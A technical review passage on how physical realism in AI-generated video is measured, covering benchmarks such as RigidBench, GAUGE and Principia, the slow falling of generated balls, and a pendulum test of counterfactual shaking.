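A simulator gives the exact position of every object in every frame, which filmed footage does not. *RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, 2026) uses this to separate different kinds of error. It has five tasks: an object falls onto a surface, a bouncy object falls onto a surface, two objects roll down facing ramps and collide, an object rolls into a row of three others, and an object drops onto a cluster of three. The simulated scenes look photorealistic and show everyday objects in places such as kitchens and living rooms. Each clip lasts 49 frames at 24 frames per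 second. A model receives the first frame and a short description, and the evaluator compares its continuation with the simulated one on 100 test scenes.

RigidBench reports ten measurements and deliberately does not combine them. They cover the overlap, position and shape of each object's outline; its path in the image and in three dimensions; depth; two kinds of whole-frame similarity; changes in an object's identity; and warping of the background. One whole-frame measure is SSIM (structural similarity), a standard score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure patch by patch and averages the results over the frame. Identical images score 1.

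The 3D trajectory error, ATE-3D, takes more steps. A tracking model follows up to 20 points on each object through the generated clip. A second model estimates how far everything is from the camera, and the evaluator fits one scale and one offset per clip to bring those estimates into line with the simulator's depths. With the known camera position, each tracked point then becomes a point in space, and a median over the points gives the object's position p̂. If p is the simulator's position, then

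ATE-3D = √(average of ‖p̂ − p‖²) / (average distance that the moving objects travel from start to end)

A value of 0.1 means that objects are typically off course by a tenth of the distance they should have travelled.

| Model | SSIM (higher is better) | 2D path error (lower is better) | ATE-3D (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 0.925 | 0.200 | 2.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.186 | 2.76 |
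| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.909 | 0.282 | 2.84 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.902 | 0.204 | 2.63 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.901 | 0.189 | 2.30 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.879 | 0.203 | 2.47 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.735 | 0.188 | 2.02 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 0.722 | 0.187 | 1.98 |

Across the eight models, those with higher SSIM tended to have larger 3D trajectory error (r = 0.89). Compared with each model outside its family, Seedance 2.0 Fast had a smaller trajectory error on at least 65% of the test scenes but a lower SSIM on at least 91%. No model led on all ten measurements.

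The correlation depends a lot on the two Seedance models, which are variants of one system. Without them, the averages in the table give a correlation of about 0.49. With the 2D path error, which is measured as a fraction of the image height and needs no depth estimate, the correlation over all eight models is about 0.34. These data support the claim that high SSIM does not identify the models with the most accurate motion, but they do not show that matching the picture more closely generally makes the motion worse.

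The ATE-3D scores are also suspiciously large. If the depth estimates were exact, an object that hung in the air would score about 1, since its error would equal the distance it should have fallen. Yet all eight averages are near 2 or above. Free fall has the largest error for every model, from 3.83 for Seedance 2.0 Fast to 5.74 for Cosmos, while the row of objects has the smallest. The free-fall drops are only 50 to 70 centimetres high, so a score of 5 would put the object about three metres off course. Much of that error probably comes from the depth estimates or from a few clips where they fail badly. Jain and Wu attribute the ranking of tasks to the length of the motion, since an early error in a fall carries over into all later frames. This can be only part of the reason, because a drop from that height takes less than 0.4 seconds of a two-second clip.

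Jain and Wu also acknowledge that a physically valid continuation can lose points, because a first frame and a description don't specify some details, such as how bouncy the object is.

### Asking a vision-language model

VLM judges need no reference, and they have become common in physics benchmarks for video because they can handle almost any prompt, from a sliced tomato to burning paper. However, they may not be able to tell whether the physics in a video is correct.

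*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement into yes/no questions. A VLM first generates them from the prompt, covering objects ("are there two pillows?"), actions ("does the grabber release the ball?") and physics ("do the pillows visibly compress?"). The questions form a graph, so if the ball is missing, every question that depends on it automatically gets a no. A VLM then answers the remaining questions one at a time from the clip.

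The VLMs wrote good questions, covering at least 95% of those that people wrote for the same prompts, but they did not answer them well. On 444 questions about 30 clips, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 88.4% of the object questions, but on only 63.4% of the action questions and 64.6% of the physics questions, where random guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse in each group. GPT-5.5 also tended to answer yes. In one clip, smoke shot out sideways like a flare, and the VLM described it as rising with a slight drift, apparently going by what smoke normally does.

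Frame rate may be part of the problem. GPT-5.5 received the clips at eight frames per second, so a fall from 60 centimetres would span about three frames, barely enough to notice acceleration. The overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48 when GPT-5.5 answered the questions and at 0.80 when people did. The VLM's perception is therefore a bigger weakness than the method, and better VLMs should make better judges.

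Asking a single broad question seems to be worse still. In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrote eight yes/no questions for each of 1,115 scenes. When they replaced each specific question with one generic question about plausibility, all three VLM judges fell to chance. This is partly due to the design, because the correct answer is yes for half of the questions and no for the rest. A judge that always gives the same reply to the generic question is therefore right half the time, regardless of how well it can assess the video. More importantly, a broad verdict doesn't identify which part of the event went wrong.

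VLM judges seem adequate for checking that the right objects are present, but they are a poor choice for deciding whether a ball falls 20% too slowly.

### Measuring what a law fixes

The remaining option is to measure the motion and test it directly against a physical law. This is difficult because we don't know how many centimetres a pixel in a generated clip represents, or whether the scene plays in real time.

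Most of the 40 tasks in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use relations in which the video's unknown units of length and time cancel. A ball launched at 45° with speed v that lands at its starting height has a maximum height H = v²/(4g) and a range R = v²/g, so H/R = 1/4 whatever the launch speed, the strength of gravity or the size of a pixel. For two pendulums in the same clip, with periods T₁ and T₂ and lengths L₁ and L₂, (T₁/T₂)² = L₁/L₂, and the frame rate cancels. For a ball that rolls without slipping, the speed divided by the product of rotation rate and radius must be 1.

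In free fall, a ball released from rest falls a distance proportional to t², so after one, two and three equal time intervals it has fallen 1, 4 and 9 units. That means it falls 1, 3 and 5 units in the successive intervals, while a ball descending at constant speed would fall 1 unit in each.

The tasks also cover optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism, sand and surface tension. For each one, a model receives an image of the set-up and a prompt that specifies how the experiment proceeds. Eight models generated four clips per task, 1,280 in total. Software tracks the objects and extracts the relevant quantities, and the deviation e from the law becomes a score between 0 and 1:

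s = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

The constant a is the error at which the score falls to one half. The physics score P is 100 times the average of a task's one or two such scores. A few tasks use yes/no tests instead.

Before P counts, a clip has to pass a consistency gate. The VLM Qwen3.6-27B gives each clip a score C from 0 to 100 for whether the required objects persist and the event is visible. If C is at least 80, the overall score is

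S = 0.15C + 0.85P

If C is below 80, the second term is zero, so a clip with C = 75 and perfect physics would get only 0.15 × 75 = 11.25. A perfectly clean, continuous clip that earns no physics points gets 0.15 × 100 = 15, which is why 15.00 appears so often in the results. On the task where a laser beam bends as it enters water, two of the eight models average exactly 15. The gate relies on a VLM, but mostly to check whether the objects are present, which VLMs do fairly well.

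Seedance 2.5 did best, with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.81. At most 15 of Seedance's points come from consistency, so it earned at least 42.76 of the 85 points available for physics, or about half. Every free-fall clip passed the gate, but the models averaged 26.61 on that task, so passing is weak evidence of correct physics.

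A physics score of zero can mean either that the clip broke the law or that the software could not extract the measurement from a clip it otherwise processed. The constant a also varies widely between tasks. For reflection in a mirror it is 90°, so a reflected ray that is 30° off still gets 0.75 on the angle measure. For the thrown ball it is 0.10, so a ratio H/R of 0.35 instead of 0.25 gets only 0.5. A model that scores high on one task and low on another therefore does not necessarily handle the first task's law better. Comparisons between models on the same task are safer.

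Gao and colleagues checked the measuring software on 480 videos, 12 per task, which they animated from the correct equations. With the gate switched off, the videos scored 97.53 on average. So the software gives high scores to correct motion in clean two-dimensional animations. The test does not show how often it gives low scores to correct motion in a blurry generated clip, or high scores to wrong motion.

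They also compared the scores with human judgement. People rated 320 of the clips on a five-point scale, and the team compared 917 pairs of clips from the same task. The measured physics scores put a pair in the same order as the reference human rating (or agreed on a tie) in 51.6% of cases. The figure was 43.4% for a VLM that scored the clips directly and 56.6% for a comparison between human annotators. The gap between measurement and people is small, but human ratings are an uncertain standard here, because someone who watches a clip once will probably miss a pendulum period that is 10% too long, which a good measurement should detect.

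*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second, broader set of measurements. Of its 25 physical dimensions, 17 rely only on numbers that specialised vision models extract, such as an object's speed or change in momentum. Across twelve model configurations, scores for mechanics and conservation laws ranged from 18.7 to 30.0, while scores for following the prompt and its conditions ranged from 55.1 to 96.8. The researchers set the thresholds for the physical scores by hand, so the size of this gap depends partly on their choices. Still, Seedance 2.5 came first among the text-to-video configurations on both measures, scoring 92.2 for following the prompt but only 30.0 for mechanics.

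### One falling ball, four scores

A worked example shows how these scores can disagree about a single event. Suppose a ball 70 pixels wide starts 60 centimetres above a table, in a clip with RigidBench's format of 49 frames at 1280 by 704 pixels. In reality it lands after 0.35 seconds and, in this simplified case, stays where it lands. Consider four generated clips:

| Generated clip | SSIM | Spatial IoU | ATE-3D | 1:3:5 score |
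|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball hangs in the air throughout | about 0.99 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The ball falls at a constant speed and lands on time | above 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The ball falls at a third of real gravity | above 0.99 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| The ball falls correctly, but all surfaces have a slightly different texture | 0.72 (assumed) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These values assume perfect tracking and depth estimates. The last column uses the Last Exam's formula for the three distances, with a = 0.10. The ball covers less than half a percent of the frame, so even when it never falls, only about 1% of the picture is wrong. The hanging ball therefore scores far higher on SSIM than the only clip with correct motion. The real averages follow the same pattern. Wan 2.2 had the highest SSIM on RigidBench but a free-fall error of 5.30, while Seedance 2.0 Fast had the lowest SSIM and an error of 3.83.

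Trajectory error and spatial IoU both detect the hanging ball, but they penalize the two wrong falls only lightly, because in both the ball follows the right line and spends most of the clip at rest in the right place. The 1:3:5 test detects the constant-speed fall but gives a perfect score to the fall at a third of gravity, which looks exactly like a normal fall in slow motion, or like the fall of a ball three times as large from three times the height. Detecting it requires knowing the drop height and the playback speed.

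## Do objects in generated videos fall, collide and roll as they should?

If the drop height and playback speed are known, researchers can measure how fast an object falls in a generated video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues did this for six image-to-video models. They rendered 75 scenes in which a sports ball, such as a basketball or tennis ball, starts between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground. Each model received the first frame and a prompt describing free fall, and generated about two seconds of video. The team ran every scene with four random seeds and used tracking software to find the frame in which the ball landed.

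### How fast the balls fall

An object released from rest falls h = ½gt² in time t, so the effective gravity in a clip is 2h/t², which should be 9.81 m/s² on Earth. At that value, a 2-metre drop takes 0.64 seconds, or about 15 frames at 24 frames per second. Wan 5B averaged 1.81 m/s², less than a fifth of the correct value, at which the same drop takes 1.49 seconds, or about 36 frames.

| Model | Mean effective gravity (m/s²) | Median (m/s²) | Middle half of clips after one clock correction (m/s²) |
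|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 4.17 to 13.69 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 4.11 to 14.11 |
| HunyuanVideo | 1.97 | 1.15 | 3.23 to 18.93 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 3.74 to 12.75 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 4.60 to 13.05 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.02 to 14.20 |

All six means are close to the Moon's gravity of about 1.6 m/s². The medians are lower because a few fast clips pull the means up (one Wan 14B clip had an acceleration of 59.98 m/s²). Free fall also gave the largest errors in RigidBench.

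The last column tests whether slow motion explains the error. If a clip runs k times too slowly, every fall takes k times as long and the effective gravity drops by a factor of k². Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimated one k per model from 30 scenes (2.12 to 2.77) and applied it to the other 45. This brought the means to between 9.39 and 13.85, but the individual clips remained widely scattered instead of moving close to 9.81, so a uniform slowdown is not the only fault.

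A more generous correction computed a separate k for each scene from two of its seeds and applied it to the other two. The team saw no substantial improvement, which is broadly true of most models but not of Veo 3. After this correction, the middle half of Veo 3's clips had accelerations between 8.60 and 11.10 m/s², so its errors are fairly repeatable for a given scene. Those errors can still be serious, because the correction uses each scene's true fall time and would also fix a model whose falls all last equally long, whatever the height.

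More detailed prompts, which stated the ball's diameter, the drop height, the camera's position and an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², did not help either. Wan 5B's average rose slightly to 2.06, while Veo 3's fell to 1.63 and Cosmos 2B's to 1.25. Visual guidance also did not help. A Wan model given both the first and last frames averaged 0.58, and a system given the ball's correct path through the picture averaged only 0.38.

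In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also measured gravitational acceleration. They recorded real laboratory experiments with motion-capture cameras, gave six video models the first frame, and used objects of known size to convert pixels into metres. They tested four of the models both with and without a negative prompt (text listing what the model should avoid), for ten configurations. For a falling rubber ball, Seedance 2.0 came closest to the real 9.81 m/s², with 1.84 m/s². The other nine configurations lay between −0.05 and 0.45 m/s². At 0.45 m/s², a 1-metre drop takes 2.1 seconds instead of 0.45 seconds.

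Wang and colleagues also checked whether the acceleration was constant, separately from whether its value was correct. Under constant acceleration, distance plotted against the square of time is a straight line whose slope gives the acceleration. Cosmos 3 Super with the negative prompt produced the straightest line, though its curvature measure was still 12.50, against 0 for the real ball. The slope implied an acceleration of 0.088 m/s². As Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue in *PhysWeep*, a clip can look natural and still have the wrong value of the parameter that governs its motion.

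### Two balls in one frame

To separate the law from the units, Thozhiyoor and colleagues put two identical balls in the same scene and released them together from different heights. Suppose one pixel corresponds to α metres and one frame to β seconds, both unknown. If the balls start y₁ and y₂ pixels above the ground and land after n₁ and n₂ frames, then

αy₁ = ½g(βn₁)² and αy₂ = ½g(βn₂)²

Dividing one equation by the other gives

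n₁²/n₂² = y₁/y₂, which is the same as t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

The scale α, the frame duration β and gravity g all cancel. The camera's focal length cancels too, provided the camera is fixed and both balls are equally far from it. The balls must also start from rest.

The test checks whether fall time grows with the square root of height, but not the strength of gravity, which cancels in the ratio. A model that generated falls under lunar gravity would therefore pass. Balls dropped from 1 and 2 metres land after 10.8 and 15.3 frames on Earth, and after 26.8 and 37.9 frames on the Moon. The squared ratio of the shorter time to the longer is ½ in both cases. It would be ¼ if both balls fell at the same constant speed, and 1 if they landed together.

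The generated balls deviated from the predicted ratio in every model. A second measure was the lag Δt, the number of extra frames the upper ball needs to fall as far as the lower ball has fallen when it lands. The two balls should fall equal distances in the same time, and they appear in the same clip, so Δt should be zero even if the clip speeds up or slows down partway through. This makes Δt even less sensitive to playback speed than the ratio.

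| Model | Mean Δt (frames) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 5B | −4.22 | −35 to 30 |
| Cosmos 2B | −2.77 | −35 to 23 |
| Wan 14B | 2.22 | −14 to 16 |
| Cosmos 14B | 4.03 | −36 to 30 |
| Veo 3 | 6.71 | −42 to 28 |

At Veo 3's median effective gravity, a 1-metre fall lasts about 24 frames, so an average lag of 6.71 frames is more than a quarter of the fall. The upper ball tended to fall faster than the lower one in the smaller Wan and Cosmos models, and more slowly in the larger ones. These means average out much larger errors in both directions. Scale or playback speed cannot explain the errors, because two balls in the same clip accelerated differently.

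The Last Exam's free-fall task also tests only the form, with a single ball. Gao and colleagues check the 1:3:5 rule and whether the ball gains equal speed in equal times. A ball that descends at constant speed fails the second check and would get about 6 of 100 physics points overall. The eight models averaged 13.88. Measurement noise may explain part of the shortfall, because calculating a gain in speed means subtracting positions to get speeds and then subtracting those speeds, and small tracking errors grow with each subtraction.

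Projectiles move sideways as they fall. A ball thrown at 45° should reach a peak height equal to a quarter of its range. On this test, the models averaged 17.67 out of 100, with up to 15 of those points available for visual consistency. MiniMax H3 scored highest, at 39.01.

### When identical motion is nearly right

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the two-ball idea to eight kinds of motion. They filmed 401 scenes, each with two objects, and used an image editor to remove the experimenter and the visible apparatus from the first frames. Edited backgrounds and lighting brought the total to 529 scenes. Five of the tests concern falling, contact and rolling:

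- Two balls dropped from different heights should have the same h/t².
- Each of them should bounce back to the same fraction of its drop height.
- Two blocks of different mass on equal slopes should reach the bottom together.
- A solid cylinder should roll down a slope faster than a hollow one of the same mass and radius, by a ratio that theory predicts.
- Of two balls that roll down a ramp into identical blocks, the one released higher up should push its block farther.

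For the first four, the law says that some quantity F is equal for both objects, and the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (F₁ + F₂)

For the pushed blocks, the score is the share of scenes with the right order. A clip scores zero if its objects do not move in roughly the expected direction. The table also includes a row for an imaginary model whose two objects always move identically. That row assumes a 2:1 height ratio for the balls and a thin-walled hollow cylinder.

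| Model | Fall | Bounce | Slope | Rolling | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 14B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Cosmos 2.5 14B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Both objects move identically | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
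| Real recordings | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two models with the highest overall scores, Wan 2.2 14B and Gemini Omni Flash, do best on the slope and rolling tests, where the objects should move identically or almost identically. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the models distinguish mass from shape. On the rolling test, a video in which the objects finish together would score about as well as a real recording.

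Identical motion would also score higher than every model on the first four tests, so the low averages cannot come only from small timing errors. Many clips must have contained no usable fall or slide. The push test supports this conclusion, since random distances would put the two blocks in the right order about half the time and no model scored above 0.07. *Principia* describes a Veo 3.1 example in which both blocks travel the same distance, and a Cosmos 2.5 14B example in which the balls jump onto the blocks and barely move them.

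These scores don't fit well with the earlier free-fall study's claim that bigger models do worse. Wan's fall score rose from 0.22 at 5 billion parameters to 0.54 at 14 billion, while Cosmos's hardly changed. In the earlier study, Wan 14B also had the narrowest range of Δt, although its median effective gravity was no higher than Wan 5B's. The larger Wan model therefore seems to make two falls more consistent with each other, but not faster.

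### Momentum and energy

A ball moving at velocity v hits a second ball of equal mass, initially at rest, head-on. Momentum is conserved, so v = v₁ + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the balls' velocities after the collision. If the collision is elastic, kinetic energy is also conserved, so v² = v₁² + v₂². Squaring the first equation and subtracting the second gives v₁v₂ = 0, so one ball must be at rest afterwards. Since the first ball cannot pass through the second, it stops and the second leaves at velocity v.

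The Last Exam's collision task asks for an elastic collision but measures only momentum, as the error (v₁ + v₂)/v − 1. The physics score halves when this error reaches 0.10. Consider four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Momentum kept | Energy kept | Physics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ball stops, the second leaves at v | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Both move on together at v/2 | 100% | 50% | 100 |
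| The first ball stops, the second leaves at v/2 | 50% | 25% | 17 |
| Both move on at v | 200% | 200% | 9 |

Two balls that stick together would therefore get full marks, even though the prompt rules this out. Even so, the eight models averaged just 5.37 on physics, and the best, MiniMax H3, got 13.01. Unreadable clips also count as zero, so momentum may have been wrong less often than these averages suggest.

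Wang and colleagues tested momentum with a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls in which a ball swung into one end should knock out the ball at the other. They compared the outgoing ball's momentum with the incoming ball's. The real cradle passed on 93% of the momentum. Six of the ten model configurations produced no valid sequence. Of the other four, Wan 2.2 with the negative prompt reached 76%, Wan 2.7 reached 55% without the negative prompt and 48% with it, and Seedance 2.0 reached 24%.

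But the prompt may have pushed the models towards low values. It gives the balls a coefficient of restitution of 0.20, meaning that they separate at a fifth of the speed at which they approach. A ball struck by an equal ball would then leave at 0.6 of the incoming speed, and after four such collisions in a row, the last ball would have about 13% of the original momentum, whereas the team measured 93%. A model that followed the prompt would therefore lose marks. The same coefficient may also explain why two conventional physics engines, which took their parameters from the team's calibration, passed on only 20% and 26% as much momentum as the real cradle.

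Physics engines also had trouble with impact in general. For the bouncing ball, the best of three engines produced a path 15.6 times as far from the real average as a single real trial typically was. Contact is hard to simulate with default settings, so physics engines, like video models, can get a bounce slightly wrong. That difficulty does not excuse errors in free fall, where a single constant determines the motion.

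### Rolling and sliding

When a ball of radius R rolls without slipping, the part of its surface touching the ground is momentarily at rest. The ball therefore advances by exactly the length of surface it rolls out, so its speed is v = ωR, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second. A ball with a radius of 5 centimetres moving at half a metre per second must turn at 10 radians per second, or about 24° per frame at 24 frames per second. A generator can easily produce a ball that moves plausibly but turns at the wrong rate, without the error standing out.

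Gao and colleagues test this by tracking a mark on the ball. Seedance 2.5 scored 75.56 in total, MiniMax H3 scored 45.82, and the average was 35.97. A ball that spins at half the correct rate would score 41.

In a second task, a solid sphere races a thin ring of the same radius down a slope. More of the ring's energy goes into rotation because all its mass is at the rim. In theory, each object accelerates at g·sin θ/(1 + I/mR²), where θ is the angle of the slope and I, the moment of inertia, is 2/5·mR² for the sphere and mR² for the ring. The ring should therefore take about 20% longer, a factor of √(10/7). Every model's average score was lower than a video showing a tie would earn.

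Friction changes the picture for a block that slides. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force mg·sin θ, and friction resists with μmg·cos θ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Dividing by m gives

a = g(sin θ − μ·cos θ)

so the mass cancels. On *GAUGE*'s 30° wooden slope, with μ of about 0.27, the formula predicts 2.61 m/s² for a wooden cube, and the team measured 2.58. Cosmos 3 Nano got fairly close with 2.06. For plastic and metal cubes, however, the best configurations reached only 0.75 and 0.43 m/s², although the real values were 2.57 and 2.67. The three real cubes behaved almost identically, so changing the material should hardly have mattered. The negative prompt, which warned against objects that defy gravity and inconsistent friction, sometimes made the slides more regular and sometimes much less so.

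A block that slides up a rough slope and back down is a harder test because friction, which always opposes the motion, adds to gravity's pull on the way up and works against it on the way down. At 30° with μ = 0.20, the block should slow down about 2.06 times as quickly as it later speeds up. MiniMax H3's score of 28.84 is almost exactly what a clip with equal accelerations in both directions would earn. The match could be a coincidence, since the score is an average over four clips, but a model that had learned how sliding looks without the effect of friction's direction would also be expected to produce symmetrical motion.

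The Last Exam's total scores are easier to interpret when compared with the score of a specific wrong clip. The last column assumes full marks for visual consistency.

| Task | Average of eight models | Best model | A wrong clip and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 26.61 | 34.54 | Ball descends at constant speed: 20.1 |
| Equal-mass collision | 15.19 | 26.06 | Struck ball leaves at half speed: 29.2 |
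| Rolling sphere | 35.97 | 75.56 | Ball spins half as fast as it should: 41.0 |
| Sphere against ring | 28.41 | 41.63 | Dead heat: 47.3 |
| Start of sliding on a tilting board | 62.70 | 98.46 | Neither block ever moves: 74.5 |
| Up and down a rough slope | 14.94 | 28.84 | Equal accelerations both ways: 28.8 |

The scoring is very loose on the tilting-board task, which appears to be the most successful of these six. Two blocks of different mass should start to slide at the same angle, but a clip still gets 0.75 for the angles if one block starts sliding at an angle 30° steeper than the other. Six of the eight models scored below a clip in which nothing happens.

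### Settled scenes and interactions

Gao and colleagues note that the easiest tasks include scenes that come to rest, such as a hanging chain or liquid in connected vessels, and that the hardest involve contact, reversal and successive events. All eight models scored between 68.85 and 76.95 on the chain and between 93.09 and 99.01 on the vessels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the relations in a stable scene are easier to satisfy and that the models may struggle to coordinate events over time.

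This is probably at least partly true. A chain at rest has a characteristic shape that appears in many photographs, so a model can produce the right final state by reproducing that shape. A collision has no standard final appearance to reproduce, because the correct speeds afterwards depend on the speeds before.

The size of the contrast is less trustworthy. In the vessels task, liquid levels that differ by half the frame height would still score 0.67 for the levels. Half of the chain's physics score depends on whether its two ends are level, which the first frame already shows. If the models got nearly full marks for that half, their average score for the chain's shape was only about 0.3. Only 56.9% of clips in the hard group passed the consistency gate, compared with 89.4% in the easy group, so some of the contrast comes from missing or broken events.

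### Why are the falls slow?

One popular explanation is slow-motion footage. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest it as one of four possible causes, but they tested none of them. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *The Pulse of Motion*. They trained a network to estimate from the motion in a clip how many frames correspond to one second of real time. In all 17 model settings they tested, the average estimate was higher than the nominal frame rate, so motion in the clips was too slow on average. Viewers also preferred clips that the team had sped up accordingly.

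This general slowness does not seem large enough to explain the slow falls. For Wan 2.2 5B, the estimated frame rate was 32.81 frames per second against a nominal 24, a slowdown of 1.37. If falls slowed down by the same factor, the effective gravity would be about 5.2 m/s², not 1.81. The comparison is rough, because the audit used text prompts about people, animals and vehicles. The estimator was also off by 9% on average on its makers' test clips, and *Seeing Fast and Slow* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that it was typically off by a factor of 3.3 on videos with a much wider range of speeds. That paper's own estimator was off by a factor of 1.9.

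The two teams also describe the training data differently. *The Pulse of Motion* attributes the problem to a mixture of normal, slow-motion and time-lapse clips without speed labels. Wu and colleagues say that models learn mainly from footage at standard rates of 24 to 60 frames per second, and therefore never learn that speed can vary. Both could be partly right. For example, if a training pipeline treated 60-frame-per-second footage as 24-frame-per-second video, ordinary motion would be slowed by a factor of 2.5. Nobody has yet measured how much the data contribute by training the same generator with and without slow footage and comparing the falls.

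The other obvious explanation is unknown scale. A fall at 1.81 m/s² looks exactly like a fall on Earth in a scene 5.4 times as large, so a model might be treating a basketball as a sphere 1.3 metres wide. The evidence against this explanation is stronger. Stating the dimensions in the prompt did not help, and neither did the ruler in the first frame of the *GAUGE* slope scenes. Scale also cannot explain why two balls in one scene accelerate differently. It could still contribute to the slowness of a single ball, but that would not help a user who needs the ball to land on time.

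Thozhiyoor and colleagues also suggest that compression in time smooths acceleration, that training for visual appeal rewards slow and graceful motion, and that models learn a sequence of stages ("ball up high", "ball lower down") instead of continuous motion. A simple lack of capacity seems unlikely, because fine-tuning Wan 5B on just 100 correct falls raised its average acceleration to 6.43 m/s².

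A simpler possible explanation is that the fall stretches to fill the clip. If a ball dropped from a height of h metres takes all of a two-second clip to land, its effective gravity is h/2 m/s², which gives 0.25 to 2 m/s² for these drop heights, with a median of about 1.1 m/s². Five of the six models had medians between 1.01 and 1.30 m/s². The Wan model that received the first and last frames probably generated five seconds of video, and its median was 0.22 m/s², close to the 0.18 m/s² expected for a five-second fall from a middling height. The *GAUGE* clips lasted between five and ten seconds, and nine of the ten configurations gave 0.45 m/s² or less.

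Clip length cannot be the whole explanation. Seedance 2.0 reached 1.84 m/s² in a *GAUGE* clip of about eight seconds, and a quarter of Wan 5B's two-second clips had an effective gravity above 2.4 m/s², which is too high for a fall from these heights to last the full two seconds. Generating the same drop at several clip lengths would test this directly. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried one-second clips, but balls hung in the air or extra objects appeared, so they kept the two-second setting.

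## When the cause is changed, does the generated motion change correctly?

A single clip does not show whether a model links a ball's fall to gravity. A generated ball that accelerates at 1.8 m/s² on Earth falls too slowly, but the model may have replayed a typical fall that happened to be slow. A replay can also be correct by luck. Changing the cause removes much of this doubt. If a scene moves from the Earth to the Moon and nothing else changes, a ball dropped from the same height should take 2.46 times as long to land. There is no reason to expect a model that replays familiar motion to slow the fall, let alone by that factor.

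According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, recent benchmarks point towards a common protocol. Researchers hold the initial state fixed, change one action or physical parameter, and check both that the affected outcome changes and that everything else stays the same. Without the second check, a model whose clips vary with every small change of wording would pass.

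### A lamp in an earthquake

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, using the lamp that hangs from a shaking ceiling. In the pendulum equation, gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to sin θ, the ceiling's sideways acceleration pushes it in proportion to cos θ, and weak damping (ζ = 0.005) slowly reduces the swing. L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period as the lamp.

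This system suits the purpose because the ceiling is the only thing that pushes the lamp, and the equation gives the lamp's correct motion for any shaking. The lamp's motion also depends on earlier shaking, because with so little damping a swing takes about a minute to shrink to a third of its size. A model therefore cannot work out where the lamp is from the ceiling's motion at that moment alone.

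The team simulated 5,206 training clips from 91 earthquake records and 15 model buildings. Each clip showed one lamp against a black background, with one of five lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. They adapted six pretrained image-to-video models: Wan 2.2 (the 14B version), HunyuanVideo 1.5, Helios, Cosmos 3 Nano, Kandinsky World Model 1.0 and SANA-Video 2.0. They froze the original weights and trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weight updates, along with the modules that feed the shaking into the model. The only training objective was flow matching.

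Each model received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's position 120 times per second, and two numbers for the lamp's length. It generated 12 seconds in six two-second windows, each starting from the last two seconds the model had generated.

Before adaptation, no model produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. After adaptation, Wan's average horizontal error on 400 unseen cases was 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel (20.4 millimetres). Four other models had errors between 22.3 and 25.7 millimetres, and SANA's error was 62.0 millimetres.

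### Stopping the earthquake halfway

A model could get low error on new earthquakes by blending similar training clips, so the team changed the shaking from the sixth second on in 24 unseen cases. They halved it, replaced it with different shaking, or stopped it, which gave 63 edited versions. The lamp's history up to the sixth second is the same with and without the edit, so any correct change afterwards must come from the shaking.

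Stopping the ceiling is a good test of whether a model has learned dynamics or only appearance. The lamp should keep swinging at its own period and lose only about 3% of its amplitude every two seconds. A model that had only learned that lamps move when ceilings move would bring it to rest. After real earthquake shaking stopped, all six models kept the lamp swinging, with losses of 2% to 6% per window.

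To score the edits, Li and colleagues compared the change that each edit should cause with the change in the generated clip:

N = RMS(Δx̂ − Δx) / RMS(Δx)

Here Δx is the true change in the lamp's sideways position relative to the ceiling, Δx̂ is the generated change, and RMS is the root mean square over time. A perfect response scores 0, and a lamp fixed rigidly to the ceiling scores 1. The team counted a branch as followed if N was below 0.5 and the two changes were positively correlated. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an error up to half as large as the true change, but a clip that repeated the unedited motion would fail because it would score above 0.74 on every branch. Wan followed 60 of the 63 branches, four other models followed between 53 and 63, and SANA followed 27.

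### Three tiers of the same law

A generated lamp can follow the shaking fairly well without obeying the full equation, because most earthquake swings are small and a simplified law describes small swings almost perfectly. The team therefore tested the law in three tiers, each requiring a more complete version of it than the last.

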